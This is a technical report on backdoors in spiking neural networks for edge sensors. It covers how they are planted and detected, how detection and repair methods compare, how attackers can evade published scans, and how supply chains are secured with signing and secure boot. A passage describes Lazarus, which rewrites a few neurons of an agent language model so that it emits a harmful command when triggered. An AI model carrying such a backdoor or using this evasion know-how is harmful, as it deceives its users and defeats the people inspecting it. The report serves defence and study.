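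A test before purchase is unlikely to include the trigger, so the counter has to run while the device is in use, when busy scenes would also set it off. If a sensor checked one recording per second and 1% of ordinary recordings looked unusual, it would raise 864 false alarms a day. That is too many for a person to investigate, but the sensor could use the alarms to decide which recordings to keep. Forty recordings the size of those in N-MNIST, at about 21 kilobytes each, would fit in less than a megabyte, and an investigator could search them for a trigger.

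## Finding and removing backdoors in spiking networks

Counting spikes can help an investigator find a trigger after a device has misbehaved, but a buyer would rather find and remove any backdoor before installing the model. Most methods for doing this were developed for conventional image classifiers, and several work poorly on spiking networks. One scan designed for spiking networks found nearly every backdoor in its designers' tests, but in another group's tests it found none on one of three datasets.

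### What the borrowed methods inspect

Buyers who have the training data can search it for poisoned recordings with a method called spectral signatures. Software runs all the recordings with one label through the trained network and measures the activity in the last convolutional layer. It finds the direction in which this activity varies most, discards the recordings that lie furthest along it, and retrains the network on the rest. The method assumes that the poisoned recordings are a small group whose activity differs clearly from that of the genuine ones.

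The study that introduced the square triggers tried this on four event datasets, and the attacks worked as well as before. On DVS128 Gesture, for example, the static square's success rate stayed at 99.3%. The software removed some clean recordings and kept poisoned ones, possibly because there were too many poisoned recordings. At a poisoning rate of 10% on N-MNIST, 6,000 triggered recordings would carry the label "0", alongside fewer than 6,000 real zeros. Discarding the most unusual 15% of that class, the cut-off used in the study, would leave more than 4,000 triggered recordings.

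STRIP checks inputs while the device is in use. It mixes each input with several clean recordings, frame by frame, and measures how uncertain the network's answers become:

entropy = −sum over classes of p × log₂(p)

Here p is the probability the network gives to a class. Entropy is 1 bit when two classes are equally likely and 0 when the network is certain of one class. Low entropy is suspicious because a trigger should keep forcing the same answer.

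On event data, this assumption often fails because the network puts nearly all the probability on one class even for clean recordings. In the square-trigger study, the average entropy was around 0.01 on event recordings, compared with about 1 on CIFAR-10 photographs. An entropy of 0.01 bits corresponds to about 99.9% of the probability on one class, so a triggered recording can hardly score lower. In some tests, the clean recordings had the lower scores. In the federated networks that Abad and colleagues tested, clean and triggered scores overlapped slightly less on CIFAR10-DVS than on the other datasets.

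Miah and colleagues reached a different result in *T-Backdoor*. When set to reject 1% of clean recordings, STRIP caught nearly every recording with a static square but could not reliably catch timing triggers. This is probably because a square stays in place when two recordings are mixed, while mixing a reordered recording with a normal one blurs the frame order that serves as the trigger.

The disagreement about static squares is harder to explain. *T-Backdoor* used ten frames per recording instead of 16, and the federated networks had learned their trigger in pieces from different devices. How the recordings were mixed could also matter, because adding two recordings keeps a square at full strength while averaging them halves it. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

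Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching, for each class, for the smallest added pattern that makes the network classify inputs as that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target. The search covers 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 photograph, but 524,288 for an event recording with 128 × 128 pixels, two polarities and 16 frames. Spikes are also all-or-nothing, so they provide little useful gradient to guide the search.

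When Li and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, its results depended more on the dataset than on the network. It classified every gesture network as clean, with or without a backdoor. It flagged every N-Caltech101 network, including the clean ones, and always identified class 89 as the target, which it never was. In *T-Backdoor*, Neural Cleanse mostly worked on N-MNIST, which has much smaller recordings, but missed two of four attacks on CIFAR10-DVS and all four on N-Caltech101. A trigger that swaps frames adds no pattern, so if Neural Cleanse flags a network with such a backdoor, it must have found some other shortcut to the target class.

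Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) raises the activity of individual neurons and checks whether the score of one class jumps. It relies on bends in a conventional neuron's response curve, which spiking neurons don't have. In tests by the square-trigger researchers, ABS flagged clean networks and identified the wrong target class in backdoored ones. The version adapted by Li and colleagues found suspicious neurons but could not build a trigger to confirm them, so it classified every network as clean.

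Jin and colleagues ran the same triggered images through a clean network and a backdoored one, and found clear differences in the accumulated voltages and spikes in one layer. But this comparison requires a network or data known to be clean, and a buyer who had a trustworthy network for the same task would use that instead of the suspect one.

### Pruning and retraining

Some repairs don't require identifying the trigger. Pruning removes neurons that rarely fire on clean recordings, because these may respond only to the trigger. Fine-tuning trains the network further on clean recordings to try to remove the backdoor. Fine-pruning prunes the network and then fine-tunes it.

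Riaño and colleagues pruned 80% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of their backdoored networks. Pruning alone cut the gesture networks' accuracy from about 90% to between 23% and 48%. A possible reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that spiking networks carry information in the timing of spikes, so they can spare very few neurons. Retraining on clean data for a tenth of the original number of rounds restored most of the lost accuracy. The table shows results after pruning and retraining for two triggers, a square covering 30% of the picture in every frame and a flash that fills six frames.

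| Dataset | Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS128 Gesture | square | 99.1% | 17.7% | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| DVS128 Gesture | flash | 99.5% | 14.8% | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| N-MNIST | square | 100% | 33.0% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| N-MNIST | flash | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | square | 95.8% | 29.4% | 67.5% | 65.2% |
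| CIFAR10-DVS | flash | 95.9% | 95.4% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Fine-pruning worked best on the gesture data, the only dataset on which anyone has shown the flash working with a real light. On the other two datasets, fine-pruning had almost no effect on the flash.

### A scan based on membrane potentials

Li and colleagues designed temporal membrane potential backdoor detection (TMPBD) for buyers who have a model's weights but no recordings. They noticed that a backdoored network is slightly biased towards the target class even on clean inputs, and that the bias appears in the membrane potentials before it appears in the spikes. For example, two output neurons with a threshold of 1.0 might have potentials of 0.9 and 0.1. Neither fires, so their spike counts are equal, but the first is much closer to firing.

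The scan has four steps:

1. For one class, the software creates three random artificial recordings. Over as many as 5,000 rounds, it adjusts them to make that class's margin as large as possible. The margin is the average potential of the class's output neurons minus the highest average potential of any other class.
2. It keeps the largest margin it found and repeats the search for every other class.
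3. It sets aside the class with the largest margin of all and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the margins of the other classes.
4. It calculates how often so large a margin would occur by chance:

p = 1 − F^K

F is the share of the fitted curve that lies below the largest margin, and K is the number of classes. If p is below 0.05, the software flags the model and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

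If F is 0.999, a network with 11 gesture classes has a p of about 0.011 and fails the test, while one with 101 classes has a p of about 0.096 and passes. The correction is reasonable because the largest of 101 margins is more likely to look extreme by chance, but it also means a backdoor has to stand out more in a network with many classes.

Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of dataset and trigger, plus ten clean networks per dataset.

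| Dataset | Static trigger found | Moving trigger found | Dynamic trigger found | Clean networks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS128 Gesture | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| N-Caltech101 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The scan found all the backdoors with dynamic triggers, which are faint and differ for every recording. It also identified the right target in all but two of the networks it correctly flagged. A similar conventional method that used firing rates instead of membrane potentials found at most eight of ten backdoors in any group, and none in some groups, which supports using membrane potentials.

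False alarms are the main weakness in these results. The test wrongly flagged four of the 30 clean networks, although a threshold of 0.05 should produce one or two false alarms. (Elsewhere the paper gives a false-alarm rate of 20% for the gesture networks instead of 10%, which would bring the total to five.) With the threshold lowered to 0.02, the test produced half as many false alarms on CIFAR10-DVS and missed no backdoors, but on the gesture data it produced just as many false alarms and missed 5% of the backdoors. To choose a good threshold, a buyer would need similar networks already known to be clean or backdoored.

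False alarms matter a lot if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor and the scan always finds it. With a false-alarm rate of 10% to 20%, more than 90% of the flagged models would be clean.

### A repair that limits what neurons receive

The same paper proposes a repair, neural dendrites suppression backdoor mitigation (NDSBM), for buyers who can't replace a flagged model. It sets upper and lower limits on the input to neurons after the first convolutional layer in each block of the network.

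The neuron in the first worked example had a threshold of 1.0 and received an ordinary input of 0.6 per step. If a trigger raised the input to 1.5, the neuron would fire at every step. With a ceiling of 0.7, its potential would be 0.7 at step 1 and 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05 at step 2, when it would first fire. Each spike takes 1.0 off the potential, so the next spikes would come only at steps 5 and 8. The ordinary input of 0.6 would pass unchanged. (Li and colleagues describe this as limiting the weights, since a spike contributes exactly the weight of its connection. Their formula actually limits the sum of all the arriving spikes, which comes to the same thing only if they arrive one at a time.)

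The limits start out too wide to have any effect. Software then narrows them using a small set of clean recordings, which need no labels:

loss = change in the classes' average potentials on clean recordings + λ × size of the limits

The first part keeps the network's behaviour on clean recordings close to the original. The second part tightens the limits, and λ sets the balance between the two.

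A buyer can also combine the two methods. The original network classifies every recording, and the limited network rechecks only those assigned to the class that TMPBD flagged. Li and colleagues tested these repairs only on DVS128 Gesture.

| Repair | Static: accuracy | Static: attack success | Moving: accuracy | Moving: attack success | Dynamic: accuracy | Dynamic: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
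| None | 98.1% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 84.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, with labels | 56.3% | 4.4% | 70.3% | 5.9% | 88.5% | 3.3% |
| NDSBM | 72.2% | 30.4% | 83.4% | 29.9% | 89.9% | 8.44% |
| TMPBD and NDSBM | 96.3% | 19.9% | 95.9% | 38.1% | 92.1% | 2.81% |

The repairs worked best against the dynamic trigger, reducing attack success from 100% to 8.44% with one method and to 2.81% with both. Square triggers remained more effective after repair, and the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for moving squares under the combined repair.

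The combined repair preserves accuracy better because most clean recordings keep their original answer. It should not affect attack success, because the original network assigned every triggered recording to the target class. All of them would therefore go on to the limited network, as they do with NDSBM alone. The drop from 8.44% to 2.81%, like the rise from 29.9% to 38.1% for moving squares, probably reflects different limits or chance.

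The test was also small. The repair used 220 of the 288 test recordings, 20 for each gesture, which left about 70 for measuring the results, so each one counted for about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Although NDSBM needs no labels, picking 20 recordings of each gesture required them, and a buyer without labels might get a less even mix.

TMPBD tests only the most suspicious class, so it has more difficulty identifying a backdoor with several targets. Li and colleagues built one in which every gesture had a different target. The attack worked only 64% of the time, and NDSBM reduced this to 16%. TMPBD would need a threshold calibrated on similar models to recognise such a backdoor.

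### Tests by a second group

In *T-Backdoor*, Miah and colleagues ran TMPBD on networks backdoored with square triggers and timing triggers. It found most of the backdoors on CIFAR10-DVS, only three on N-MNIST and none on N-Caltech101.

The N-MNIST result fits a limit that Li and colleagues had already described. A network can recognise some digits from a few pixels, so a class with no backdoor can look like a backdoor target. They reached up to 97% accuracy on N-MNIST by adjusting the length of the search and the number of artificial recordings. But a buyer could make these adjustments only with example networks already known to be clean or backdoored.

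On N-Caltech101, Li and colleagues found 28 of 30 backdoors, which directly conflicts with Miah and colleagues' results. Timing triggers can't fully explain the difference, because Miah and colleagues' scan also missed the square triggers. Miah and colleagues used an 18-layer spiking network and ten frames per recording, whereas Li and colleagues followed the network designs and training settings of the original square-trigger study. TMPBD reads only the last spiking layer, so its accuracy could depend on how a network is built. If so, a buyer can't assume that the published detection rates apply to a vendor's design.

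Miah and colleagues also tried to repair the networks. They made 63 attempts, using six methods (one at two settings) against three timing triggers on three datasets. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in 47 attempts, and the researchers counted only seven of the 63 as meaningful repairs. They did not test NDSBM.

Adversarial neuron pruning produced the only near-perfect repair. It reduced the delay trigger's success on N-MNIST from 99.97% to 0.1% and kept accuracy at 99.1%, but at the same setting the reordering trigger still worked 100% of the time. On N-Caltech101, the method cut the accuracy of all three networks with timing triggers to below 10%, which made them useless whether or not the backdoor survived.

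The paper suggests a new way to detect timing triggers, based on which neurons fire at each step. On the two harder datasets, about two thirds of the spikes differed between a clean recording and its triggered version. This is still far from a working detector, because it compares each recording with its own clean original, which a device in use would not have. A harmless delay of one frame would also change which neurons fire at each step.

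### Why fine-tuning results disagree

Three groups fine-tuned spiking networks with static square triggers, and their results range from almost complete removal to no effect.

| Tests by | Dataset | Clean recordings used | Attack success before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riaño and colleagues | DVS128 Gesture | full clean dataset | 99.1%, 69.0% | 90.6%, 88.1% |
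| Li and colleagues | DVS128 Gesture | 220 | 100%, 4.4% | 98.1%, 56.3% |
| Riaño and colleagues | N-MNIST | full clean dataset | 100%, 99.9% | 99.3%, 99.1% |
| Miah and colleagues | N-MNIST | 500 | 100%, 100% | 99.3%, 99.3% |
| Riaño and colleagues | CIFAR10-DVS | full clean dataset | 95.8%, 85.3% | 67.5%, 65.9% |
| Miah and colleagues | CIFAR10-DVS | 100 | 100%, 100% | 70.3%, 70.4% |
| Miah and colleagues | N-Caltech101 | 100 | 98.4%, 98.4% | 73.0%, 71.7% |

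The amount of retraining seems to explain much of the difference on gestures. Li and colleagues trained for 50 rounds on 220 recordings, which nearly erased the backdoor but also lowered the network's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. Riaño and colleagues trained for only four rounds on far more data, and the network stayed accurate but kept most of the backdoor.

The size of the clean set probably matters too. With 100 recordings for the 101 classes of N-Caltech101, at least one class has no example. Fine-pruning shows a similar pattern. With the full clean dataset, it cut the success rate of a static square trigger on CIFAR10-DVS to 29%, but with 100 recordings the rate stayed at 100%. However, the square covered 30% of the picture in the first case and 10% in the second.

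The backdoor in N-MNIST networks resisted fine-tuning even with all the data, probably because clean digits send few spikes through the connections from a trigger in the corner, so more training barely changes those weights. The network also makes so few errors on clean digits that there is little to correct. Gestures and the noisy CIFAR10-DVS recordings produce events in the corners, so retraining is more likely to overwrite the backdoor.

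A network's design and training history can also affect the outcome. When Jin and colleagues used only clean data to convert their networks and train them further, attack success fell by an average of 33 percentage points in one design and 14 in another, and accuracy rose in both.

Poorly chosen repair settings can make a backdoor seem harder to remove than it is. In *BadSNN*, Miah and colleagues tested five repairs on networks that classify ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning cut the accuracy of networks with three older kinds of backdoor from about 70% to about 10%. Careful retraining on clean data should not reduce accuracy that much, so the settings were probably too aggressive.

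On CIFAR-10, the BadSNN attack still succeeded 73% to 98% of the time after each of the five repairs. On CIFAR-100, a pruning method called CLP cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 7%, and accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, but the paper describes CLP as ineffective against BadSNN. A buyer could also weaken this backdoor with less effort by resetting the firing threshold to the value used in training.

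### Attackers who know the defence

An outside trainer who plants a backdoor can download a published scan, run it on the model before delivery, and adjust the model until it passes. Tests against attackers who ignore the defence therefore overstate how well it works.

Li and colleagues tried to get a static square backdoor past TMPBD by adding penalties during training. They succeeded, but one penalty cut accuracy by about 17% and nearly eliminated the attack, while the other cut accuracy by about 27% and attack success by about 29%. A buyer would probably reject either model. But they tested only one trigger on one dataset, and they designed both the defence and the attacks on it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet explored evasion that spreads a backdoor's signal over time. The networks in *T-Backdoor* passed the scan on N-Caltech101 even though they were not built to evade it.

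Fine-pruning did worse against an informed attacker. In the square-trigger study, the attacker planted a backdoor in a CIFAR10-DVS network knowing that the client would fine-prune it. After fine-pruning, the attack still worked 100% of the time, and accuracy had fallen by only one percentage point. Buyers can make evasion harder by using several methods and not telling the supplier which ones.

### What an edge buyer can run, and where

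Scanning a small network is quick. Li and colleagues ran TMPBD on a gesture network in 14 minutes 30 seconds with an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. NDSBM took 2 minutes 24 seconds. Training the network took 18 minutes 45 seconds, so a buyer who had labelled recordings could train a new one in little more time than the scan takes. The scan is more useful to buyers without such recordings, and it needs much less graphics memory than training does. Each class needs its own search, so at the same speed per class, a network with 101 classes would take a little over two hours, though several cards could share the work.

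Running the scan on the sensor is impractical. A single scan on a graphics card that draws several hundred watts would use roughly ten times the energy in a 10 watt-hour battery. TMPBD also needs membrane potentials and gradients, which a chip built to run a finished network may not provide. The buyer or a testing laboratory would have to run the scan on a PC for each new version of the model. The PC should simulate the compiled network, which is only possible if the vendor lets customers export the network's rounded weights and thresholds.

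STRIP, however, has to run on the device and uses far more energy. If it mixes each recording with ten clean ones, the network has to classify ten extra recordings every time. In the gesture sensor from the battery example, that would cut the whole device's battery life from 22 days to about four. The sensor could save most of the extra energy by checking only the answers that start a machine, such as "go".

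The combined repair needs less computation. If all 11 gestures were equally common, the limited network would recheck about one recording in 11, adding roughly 9% to the computation. But the chip would have to support limits on its neurons' input, and a chip with fixed neuron circuits might not.

A scan on a PC can also miss behaviour that appears only on other hardware. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors that depend on which hardware runs the model. They survived moderate input noise but weakened rapidly once the noise exceeded about 1,000 times the smallest step the number format can represent. For a 32-bit number close to 1, that is only about 0.0001, so adding a little random noise to the input could be a simple defence, though it would not help against a malicious circuit in the chip.

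How much a negative result should reassure a buyer depends on the trigger. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a square-trigger backdoor, and the scan catches 90% of these backdoors and passes 90% of clean models. A pass then lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If the backdoor instead uses a timing trigger that the scan never catches, a pass leaves the chance at about 1%. The buyer doesn't know which trigger an attacker would choose, so a test report containing only "no backdoor found" is of little use. It should include the scan and its settings, the model version, and the triggers and network designs on which the scan has worked before.

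## Signatures, provenance records and checks on the device

A test report is only useful if the tested model is the one in the product. Model files pass through several companies, and any of them could alter a file after the test. Hashes and digital signatures reveal such changes with little effort, and a provenance record gives a verifiable history of a dataset, model or chip. None of these can show that the model had no backdoor when it was tested.

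### How hashes and signatures work

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) whatever the file's size. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If someone changed a stored firing threshold from 80 to 64, the file's hash would no longer match the original hash.

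Hashes also catch changes that a count of the total events can miss, such as reordered frames and retimed events, because these changes alter the file and therefore its hash. To detect them, the buyer needs the hash of the clean original from someone other than the attacker.

A digital signature ties a hash to a signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. An attacker who alters the file can compute its new hash, but can't produce a valid signature for it without the private key.

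A model usually consists of several files, so a signature on the weights alone would leave the neurons' settings unprotected. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file, including weights, configuration files and datasets, and puts one signature on the list. The signature covers the firing thresholds if they are in one of those files, but not if a compiler or the device's own software sets them later.

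Attackers can steal private signing keys. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explains how Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, receives a certificate that typically lasts about ten minutes, signs the model and enters the signature in a public log, after which the key is no longer needed. Someone who broke into the publisher's account could still sign a malicious model, but the real publisher could find the entry in the log.

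### From recordings to sensor

Suppose the maker of the gesture sensor wants a signed record of every step. The contractor who makes the recordings would first hash each one together with its label, then sign the list of hashes. For a dataset the size of DVS128 Gesture, which has 1,464 recordings, the list takes up about 47 kilobytes.

The contractor can also build a Merkle tree by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. To prove that a recording belongs to the dataset, the contractor needs to supply only 11 other hashes, or 352 bytes. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a related method that lets a trainer prove whether a recording was in the training data without revealing the others. If an investigator later identifies a poisoned recording, the maker could use such records to find every model trained on it.

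The trainer then signs a record that links the dataset's hash, the training code and the settings to the hash of the finished model. For a spiking network, the settings should include the neuron settings. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its release. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives the full procedure.

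Quantization changes the weights, so the trainer's signature doesn't match the compiled file. In CoSAI's scheme, the company that quantizes a model has to sign the new version. Its record should list the hashes from before and after conversion, the compiler version, the number format and any reference examples the compiler used. A second company could then repeat the conversion with a trusted copy of the compiler to check whether the first used a malicious tool like QURA.

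The device checks the signature before it runs the model. CoSAI advises doing this both after downloading the file and immediately before loading it into memory.

| Step | What the signature covers | What a successful check shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Hashes of recordings and labels | The files are the ones the supplier signed | The supplier poisoned them before signing |
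| Training | Hashes of the data, code and finished model; settings | The trainer says that these inputs produced this model | The record is false, or the inputs are poisoned |
| Conversion | Hashes of the model before and after; compiler version; number format | The compiled file comes from the named company | The compiler added a backdoor, or rounding activated one |
| Device | The compiled model and its settings | The device has the approved files | The chip runs them incorrectly |

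People who test a model can sign statements too. CoSAI's scheme allows claims about a model's properties, such as a test score. A laboratory could sign a statement that the file with a given hash passed a specific scan at specific settings. If it scanned only the 32-bit version, the hash wouldn't match the compiled file on the device, which would show that the result doesn't apply to that file.

A dishonest trainer can sign a backdoored model, and the model will pass every check in the table. The Keenadu malware reached tablets in files with valid signatures. A signature still makes it harder for the trainer to deny responsibility. CoSAI suggests that buyers reduce their trust in anyone found to have signed a false claim. Losing that trust would matter more to an established chip company than to a front company set up for one sale.

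A matching hash doesn't guarantee that a model will behave the same way on every chip. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes language-model weights that stay harmless on an Nvidia graphics processor but run a command on an Apple computer, because the two devices round numbers slightly differently. A signed test result should therefore include the hardware used.

### Signing standards and bills of materials

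The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, runs the Model Signing project, which released version 1.0 of its software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). CoSAI reports that Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures when someone uploads a model, when a developer picks it for an application and when it becomes the starting point for another model.

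Signing is still far from routine. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, labels the software "alpha", an early stage of development. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found signatures on fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face, which had offered an older signing method. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) write in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that claims about how a model was trained and released are rarely cryptographically linked to the model itself. CoSAI lists signing for edge devices among the areas that need more research.

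The OpenSSF format accepts any file, so it can cover event recordings, neuron settings or a compiler's log. But a hash doesn't reveal what a file contains, and a valid signature doesn't show that the supplier included everything. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add descriptive fields. Their examples included training data sources, model version, hardware and compliance information, but not neuron settings, quantization settings or compiler versions.

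SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of guidelines for recording how someone produced a piece of software. SLSA's *Build* page defines three levels above zero:

- At level 1, the producer supplies a record of who built the software, by what process and from which main inputs. Anyone could easily forge it.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so changes made after the build become detectable.
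- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that users control. Forging a record would then require a weakness that most attackers couldn't exploit.

Google (2023) argued that training a model is a kind of build, so SLSA's guidelines apply to it, but said SLSA needed more work to describe datasets and pretrained models. Converting a model for a chip fits SLSA more easily, since it takes one file and produces another. The record of the conversion should include the compiler version and quantization settings.

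Google Cloud notes that developers frequently train models in improvised steps that no central file records. Even an honest contractor who adjusted a gesture network by hand over several weeks might be unable to supply a complete training record.

A model's SLSA level doesn't depend on the level of its inputs, so a level 3 model could come from a dataset with no record. The specification for SLSA version 1.2 also does not cover producers who intentionally make malicious software, and it offers no solution to that problem for closed-source products. If a chip vendor's own compiler adds a backdoor, a level 3 service would accurately record that the vendor used that compiler.

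An AI bill of materials lists the data, models and software that went into a system. SPDX and CycloneDX are two common formats for software bills of materials, and Sigstore's signing tool Cosign works with both. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes another option, a standard for detecting tampering with photographs and video that has been extended to cover datasets, software and models.

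Whatever the format, a buyer of a spiking model needs some details that a buyer of ordinary software would not:

- hashes of the raw event recordings, with their original timestamps, and the rule for turning them into frames;
- each layer's threshold, leak and reset rule, both in training and as delivered, and the number of time steps;
- the number format, rounding method and reference examples used in quantization;
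- the compiler version and the hash of its output;
- the chip model and the version of its firmware.

The buyer can require signed provenance records in the contract. These records would help an investigator check, for example, whether a supplier had raised the firing thresholds after training. But the supplier fills them in, so someone still has to check the most important entries.

### Repeating or proving the training

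A second firm can check a training record by repeating the training with the same code, data, settings and random starting values. If it gets a file with the same hash, the record is almost certainly accurate. This would catch a trainer who had secretly used poisoned data or raised the thresholds for some examples.

Getting an identical file is difficult because computers round numbers when adding, so the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. In a spiking network, this small difference can decide whether a neuron reaches its threshold, and one extra spike then affects every later weight update. Both firms would need the same hardware and software, with settings that fix the order of operations and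 often slow training.

Rerunning the training takes only minutes for a small gesture network. Persuading the trainer to hand over the code and data may be harder. An exact rerun also reproduces any backdoor that comes from the declared data or code, so someone has to inspect those too.

Independent retraining, in which the second firm writes its own code and starts from different random values, avoids the need for an exact match. The two sets of weights will have little in common, so the buyer can compare only the networks' answers. These would mostly agree on ordinary recordings even if one network had a backdoor, so agreement in a test before purchase is weak evidence that neither has one.

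The second network is more useful inside the product. The sensor could report "go" only when both networks agree, so an attacker would have to compromise both. Running two networks of the same size on every recording would cut the battery life in the earlier example from 22 days to about 15. Running the second one only when the first answers "go" would shorten it by about one day, if all 11 gestures were equally common. The chip would also need enough memory for both networks. If both firms trained on the same poisoned recordings, both networks could have learned the same trigger.

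In a proof-of-training scheme, the trainer supplies evidence that training on particular data with a particular procedure produced the model. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe one by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in which the trainer gives a verifier a transcript of the training. The verifier also needs the whole dataset. A buyer who supplied the data already has it, but a model vendor may want to keep its own data secret.

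Zero-knowledge proofs could solve this, because they show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. However, they require a lot of computation or produce large proofs. Meiklejohn and colleagues found no system that had scaled to large models with reasonable proof sizes and running times. A network with a few thousand parameters would be much easier, although a spiking network repeats its calculations at every time step, which adds computation.

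Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the stated data and procedure produced the model. It would expose a cloud service that secretly poisoned the buyer's dataset, but not a data supplier who poisoned the recordings before the buyer received them.

### Comparing a model with its original

Some attackers alter a model after training. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to plant a backdoor in a finished language model by changing fewer than ten neurons. The method, Lazarus, targets AI agents that can run commands on a computer. It uses dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on the model's ordinary output. The attacker rewrites their weights so that, when the trigger appears, each one makes the model produce the next piece of a harmful command.

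Changing seven of more than 12,000 neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters made it predict the whole command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the ordinary ones. The attacker needed only 23 examples, seven of them with the trigger. A 27-billion-parameter model was harder to attack, with a success rate of 51% using 23 examples and 84% using about 2,400. These rates come from recorded sessions, so they don't show how often an agent acting freely would run the command.

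The alterations were hard to detect with ordinary tests. On a set of mathematics competition problems from 2025, two altered versions of the larger model solved 57.5% and 60.4% on average, compared with 61.7% for the original. On a test of computer tasks, both altered versions scored 42%, compared with 47% for the original. A buyer who had only an altered version would have had no reason to suspect it from these scores.

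Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announced the work on November 10 and stressed that advanced AI agents can find such changes. The results in the paper are more mixed. Zeng and colleagues asked two AI models to inspect 114 altered models and 103 clean ones, without giving them the originals:

| Inspector | Altered models flagged | Altered models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models called clean |
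|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

The remaining inspections were inconclusive, including GPT-6 Astra's inspections of nearly every clean model. A purpose-built detector did better on a smaller test set, flagging 32 of 35 altered models and 3 of 31 clean ones, but it had been trained on other models altered by the same method. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, argues in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that catching experimental changes doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it.

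Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. If nobody should have changed the file, comparing hashes is enough. If someone changed it for a legitimate reason, such as training it for a new task, the buyer has to look at how the changes are distributed. Zeng and colleagues point out that ordinary further training makes small changes to many weights, while their attack makes large changes to a few neurons.

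Suppose a buyer measures how far the weights of each of a layer's 1,000 neurons have moved, and calculates the layer's total change as the square root of the sum of the squared distances. Further training that moves every neuron by 0.05 produces a total of √(1,000 × 0.05²) = 1.58. An attacker who changes only three neurons, by 0.9 each, produces a total of √(3 × 0.9²) = 1.56. The totals are nearly the same, but the largest change to a single neuron is 18 times as large in the second case, so the buyer should compare neurons individually.

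The same comparison might expose HAMLOCK, the attack split between the model and the chip, because it alters the weights of one to three neurons. The buyer would need its own copy of the model and a chip that lets it read the weights back, and many chips may not allow this.

Comparing the size of changes would not expose QURA, which moves each weight by no more than one rounding step. A comparison also does not help if a contractor planted the backdoor during the original training, because no clean version exists. The method is therefore most useful to a sensor maker for checking a model it trained itself, or one that has already passed inspection, each time another company has handled it.

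### Secure boot and encrypted models

Checks on the device matter because an attacker may reach the device long after the buyer has inspected the files. Secure boot begins with a small program and a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. When the device starts, this program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, and that software checks the next piece in the same way.

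Checks on the device need to cover the model and its settings. The AKD1500, for example, can load both from external flash memory. If secure boot covered only the host processor's software, someone who opened the case could rewrite the weights in that memory and the check would still pass. The processor should also copy the model into protected memory before checking it, so that nobody can replace it between the check and its use.

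Most published measurements of the time and memory needed for signing and verification come from servers. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 14-gigabyte model in 0.88 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Verifying a signature took about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing. Signing large models used between 364 and 685 megabytes of memory, hundreds of times as much as the AKD1500 has on the chip. But a sensor doesn't need to run that software, and can hash a file in small blocks with very little memory.

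By a rough estimate, a sensor could run the check using little energy. Suppose its processor runs at 100 megahertz, uses 10 milliwatts and needs 50 clock cycles to hash each byte. Hashing 1 megabyte would take half a second and use 5 millijoules, less than the estimated 9 millijoules for classifying one gesture. Running the check at every startup or once an hour would barely affect the battery, but running it once a second would add 5 milliwatts to the average power draw and cut the battery life in the earlier example from 22 days to about 17.

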